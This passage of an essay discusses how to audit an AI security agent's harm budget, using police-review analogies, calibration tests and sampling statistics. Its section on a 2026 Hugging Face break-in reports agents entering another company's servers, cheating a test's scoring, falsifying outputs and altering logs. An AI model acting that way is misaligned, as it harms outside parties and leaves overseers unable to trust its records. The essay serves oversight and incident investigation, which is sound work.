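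The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach and sent the case back. A court has to consider all the relevant events before the shot, including the reason for the stop and how both men had behaved. Earlier events can help either side. In a 2014 case, police shot a driver whose car had nearly stopped, and the shooting was lawful partly because he had just led them on a reckless five-minute chase.

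The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether to count it against Felix that he had endangered himself by jumping onto the car. In the Gibraltar case, the European Court of Human Rights counted the authorities' earlier mistakes against them. An audit of an AI agent should also count earlier mistakes, because its main purpose is to prevent the next harm, and the mistake that made the harm necessary is often the easiest to fix.

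### Reviewing one disconnection

Suppose the hospital's agent disconnects the pharmacy network for two hours. It expects to cut off 10 people, so the charge is 20 user-hours. But 30 extra staff are there for a training course, so 40 people lose service and the actual harm is 80 user-hours.

Whether the charge was reasonable depends on what the agent could have known. If the agent could read a staff rota that listed the course, the charge was too low. If nobody had entered the course on the rota, the charge was reasonable and the hospital needs to fix the rota. The auditor should record 80 user-hours of realised harm whoever was at fault, because the staff lost that much service.

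The auditor then has to ask whether a less harmful option existed, and, as in the Barnes case, that means looking at earlier events as well as the final moment. Suppose that three hours earlier, one account had tried to log in to hundreds of machines. Blocking it would have caused one user-hour of disruption, but the agent did nothing. By the afternoon the intruder had spread so far that only a full disconnection would work. An auditor who reviewed only the final minute would find the disconnection necessary and miss that 79 of the 80 user-hours were avoidable.

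For such a review, the software has to save several things before the agent acts:

- the alerts and data available to the agent, from the first sign of trouble
- the plans it considered, with the estimated harm and chance of success of each
- the charge, and the version of the software that calculated it
- the remaining balance, and the name of anyone who approved an exception.

A record made afterwards is weaker evidence, because someone who knows the outcome can write a justification to fit it. In the Barnes case, a dashboard camera had recorded the stop, so the courts had evidence besides Felix's account.

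Unlike a police board, software auditors can also restore the network's state from that morning in a test copy and run the agent 100 times. If it blocks the suspicious account in 95 runs, the real failure was probably bad luck, but if it does so in only 10, the hospital has a fault to fix. This works only if the hospital has kept the exact version of the model and the agent behaves in the test as it would on the real network.

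### Warning systems that count incidents

Reviewing every action in this depth would take too long, so an auditor needs a way to choose which ones to review. Many US police departments use early intervention systems, which flag officers for review after a certain number of incidents. Police Chief Magazine's *Building Better Early Intervention Systems* (2016), written by Charlotte police staff and outside researchers, lists the thresholds that Charlotte set in 2005, including three uses of force in 90 days, two accidents in 180 days and three complaints in 180 days.

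The idea can work. The system once flagged a Charlotte police officer whose arrests caused an unusual number of injuries. A supervisor found that he used force at the right times but performed takedowns incorrectly, and the injuries fell sharply after he took a refresher course.

Most flags were less useful. Carton and colleagues compared the fixed counts with a statistical model that used 432 facts about each officer's history, work and patrol area. They used past data to test how well each method predicted which officers would have an adverse event in the following year, such as an unjustified use of force, a preventable accident or a complaint that investigators upheld.

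| | Fixed counts | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Officers flagged | 667 | 475 |
| Flagged, and had an adverse event | 43 | 48 |
| Flagged, but had none | 624 | 427 |
| Not flagged, but had an adverse event | 40 | 35 |
| Share of flags that were right | 6.4% | 10.1% |

The model reduced false flags by 32% and increased correct ones by 12%. (The paper's introduction once applies the 32% to missed officers, but those fell only from 40 to 35.) The fixed counts did little better than chance. They flagged 44% of the 1,509 officers, including 43 of the 83 who had an adverse event. Flagging 44% at random would have included about 37 of the 83.

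How much a model helps is less certain. Helsby, Carton and colleagues (2018) reported in *Early Intervention Systems* that, in preliminary results for the same department, correct flags rose by 75% and false flags fell by 20%. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System* (2026) examined more than 2,000 Phoenix officers and found that none of the department's indicators and thresholds had a predictive validity above 4%. Introducing the system was not associated with a significant fall in problem behaviour.

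In *Predicting Police Misconduct*, however, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) found that ranking Chicago officers by their complaints over the past two years captures much of what a complex model can predict. Including the seriousness of past events improved predictions only a little. Even complaints that investigators had not upheld helped predict later misconduct.

These findings are compatible. A count contains useful information, but Charlotte applied the same cut-off to an officer who worked the midnight shift in a high-crime area and one who patrolled the business district in the morning. A hospital that flagged any agent after three large outages would make the same mistake, because an agent that guards the emergency department faces more intrusions than one that guards the canteen. The hospital would do better to rank agents by how far their realised harm exceeds their charges,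 and to include small discrepancies as well as large ones.

Even when a risk ranking is good, most of the harm occurs outside the top-ranked cases. Stoddard and colleagues found that the 5% of Chicago officers with the highest predicted risk accounted for only about 22% of on-duty misconduct over two years. An auditor should therefore also review a random sample of unflagged actions.

Fixed thresholds are also easy to game. According to Carton and colleagues, officers can stay below them by not reporting an incident or by not taking an action they should have taken. If the hospital kept retraining its agent to avoid flags, the agent might learn to ignore intrusions. The Council on Criminal Justice notes that the effect of systems that flag officers depends on what supervisors do after a flag as well as on how accurate the flag is.

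### Comparing charges with outcomes

A single charge of 20 user-hours can be reasonable even if the outage causes 80 user-hours of harm, but if outages keep causing four times the harm charged, something is wrong. A calibration check looks for this pattern by grouping similar charges and comparing them with the harm that occurred.

Suppose the hospital's charges are meant to equal the expected harm, and the agent carried out 120 disconnections last year:

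| Charge per action | Actions | Total charged | Realised harm | Realised harm per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 user-hours | 80 | 400 | 280 | 3.5 |
| 15 user-hours | 30 | 450 | 390 | 13 |
| 60 user-hours | 10 | 600 | 780 | 78 |
| All | 120 | 1,450 | 1,450 | 12.1 |

The totals match exactly, so an auditor who checked only the bottom row would find nothing wrong. But the groups show that the budget overestimates the harm from small actions and underestimates the harm from large ones. This is dangerous because it makes drastic responses look less harmful than they are compared with mild ones.

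The auditor also has to rule out chance. If $\bar h$ is the average realised harm in a group of $n$ actions, $c$ the charge and $s$ the standard deviation of the realised harm, the usual test calculates

$$z=\frac{\bar h-c}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

A $z$ beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance. For the smallest charges, with $s=4$, $z$ is about −3.4, so the hospital can be confident that it is overcharging. For the largest, with $s=45$, $z$ is only 1.3. If the gap stayed the same, $z$ would reach 2 after 25 such actions, which would take two and a half years at ten a year.

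The check is therefore weakest for the actions that matter most. The hospital shouldn't wait for proof before raising the charge from 60 to 78, because the higher charge has little downside if it's wrong. A vendor with 1,000 similar hospitals would see 25 large disconnections in about a day, but pooled data could hide a problem that only one hospital has.

Charges set at the 95th percentile, as in the simulated purchasing fleet, need a different check. The realised harm should exceed the charge in about 5% of actions, or about six in 120. If it exceeded the charge 12 times, the auditor should suspect the charges, because correct ones would produce 12 or more excesses less than 2% of the time. Bank supervisors test value-at-risk models in a similar way. Counting excesses ignores their size, though, so a loss just above the charge counts the same as one 100 times larger.

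Two gaps remain even with plenty of data. If charges measure harm relative to a safe default, the auditor can count the people who lost service but can't observe what would have happened under the default. And an action the budget blocked caused no harm that the auditor could compare with its charge. If the hospital greatly overcharges for one type of disconnection, the software will keep refusing it, so there will be no outcomes to reveal the error. The hospital would have to test such actions on a copy of its network, or study the occasions when a manager approved one.

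### Estimating what nobody recorded

All these checks rely on recorded harm. To estimate unrecorded harm, an auditor can compare the ledger with a list that other people keep, such as the hospital IT helpdesk's call log.

Suppose the ledger contains 120 outages and the helpdesk recorded 60 that turn out to be the agent's work. Only 45 are on both lists, so the ledger missed 15 that the helpdesk caught. It captured 45 of the helpdesk's 60, or 75%. If it captured the same share of all outages, the true total is

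$$\frac{120\times 60}{45}=160$$

The two lists together contain 135 outages, so about 25 more are on neither. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations from repeated catches.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make an outage more likely to be on the other. But long outages are more likely to appear on both lists, and short ones at night may appear on neither, so the true total is probably above 160. The lists also have to be compiled separately. If helpdesk staff copied outages from the ledger, the overlap would be almost complete and the ledger would look far more complete than it is.

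### How much can a clean record prove?

For the most serious harms, the auditor may have no events to compare. Suppose an agent has completed 300 independent runs without harming anyone. If the true rate of harm were 1% per run, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 runs would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor can therefore rule out rates above 1%, but not lower rates. More generally, $n$ runs without harm rule out rates above roughly $3/n$.

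At 120 intrusions a year, the hospital would need two and a half years to collect 300 runs. It would then know only that the agent probably causes serious harm less than 1.2 times a year.

Confirming the EU's indicative figure for driverless vehicles, one death in ten million hours, would take far more evidence. By the same rule, a manufacturer would have to show about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a fleet of 1,500 vehicles five and a half years if each ran ten hours a day. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours. The hospital calculated that the agent contributes to 0.005 deaths a year after the precautions. Confirming that would take 600 years at one hospital. With 1,000 hospitals it would take about seven months, but the vendor might have replaced the model by then.

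The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten groups of 30, each group faces a single type of attack, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. After a standard correction, they are equivalent to about 19 independent runs. The clean record then rules out only rates above roughly 15%.

An auditor can partly get round this by counting events that come before an injury. Suppose that 12 times a year, disconnections leave a ward without medication records for more than ten minutes, and clinicians estimate that one such gap in 100 leads to a serious injury. That implies 0.12 serious injuries a year. The hospital can measure how often the gaps occur fairly well within a year or two, and can prevent some of them. The one-in-100 figure is still a judgement, so the result is a better-informed estimate rather than a proof.

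### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, where earlier accounts had assumed one or two.

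Those figures come from the nearest thing to an independent review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI held the agents' records and gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. METR stated that, apart from removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

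Greenblatt (2026), the researcher from Redwood, set out the limits of the review in a summary. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The investigators took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

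OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. But OpenAI chose those advisers, so the affected company and the public still had no independent measure of the damage.

The review was therefore good evidence of why the agents acted. Most often they joined the attack to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. A court applying the Graham rule would ignore such motives, but an auditor needs them to predict whether the behaviour will recur. To compare the harm charged to a budget with the harm that occurred, the auditor would also have needed to know the extent of the breach, which the agreement left out.

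A harm budget would probably have recorded very little. The test was supposed to keep the agents isolated, so OpenAI would have had no reason to set a charge for actions on another company's servers. Software that charged every unrecognised connection at the highest rate might have stopped the agents early, but only if the connection passed through that software. Hugging Face's staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the company's own logs, which shows that records kept by those harmed can reveal what an operator's ledger has missed.

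The operator's records may also be unreliable. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs the agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were easy to spot. The agents also altered some logs, though the investigators did not see them change the original records behind the transcripts. An operator should therefore keep both the ledger and the evidence behind it where agents have no write access.

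### When the victim hears too late

Those people can check their records only if they know something happened. Suppose the hospital's agent is tracing an intruder in June and enters a supplier's database without permission. It does little damage, but the hospital doesn't tell the supplier until September.

The delay alone could make an audit fail. A monthly budget would have reset three times before the supplier knew there was anything to investigate. If the supplier deletes its access records after 60 days, it can no longer find out what the agent saw in June. The United Nations principles require police who injure someone to ensure that relatives or close friends are told as soon as possible. An operator should notify the owner of an affected system just as promptly.

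The example also shows a limit of any budget that counts only harm. The agent entered another company's system without permission, but because it did little damage, it would use little of the budget, and that month's record might show no problem. An audit therefore needs a separate list of violations, such as entering a system the operator does not control, which count however little harm they cause.

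### Who should investigate?

Before its August report, METR had proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in more depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would like independent researchers to carry out those investigations, or at least review them. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the METR report went further, calling for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, and for laws to compel that access when an incident is severe enough.

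METR's three investigators learned a great deal in six days, so voluntary access is worth having. But a company that grants access can also exclude certain dates and questions. The comparison with air crashes is useful here because an airline cannot choose which part of a flight crash investigators may study.

A legal duty would need a trigger, and an operator's own estimate of the harm would be a poor one because, like JPMorgan's traders, an operator close to the threshold would gain from a lower figure. Facts that other people can check, such as an injury to a patient or an agent's entry into someone else's system, would be a safer trigger. The hospital could accept the same terms in advance by giving its health regulator a live copy of the agent's records, so the regulator could start an investigation without asking the hospital for evidence.
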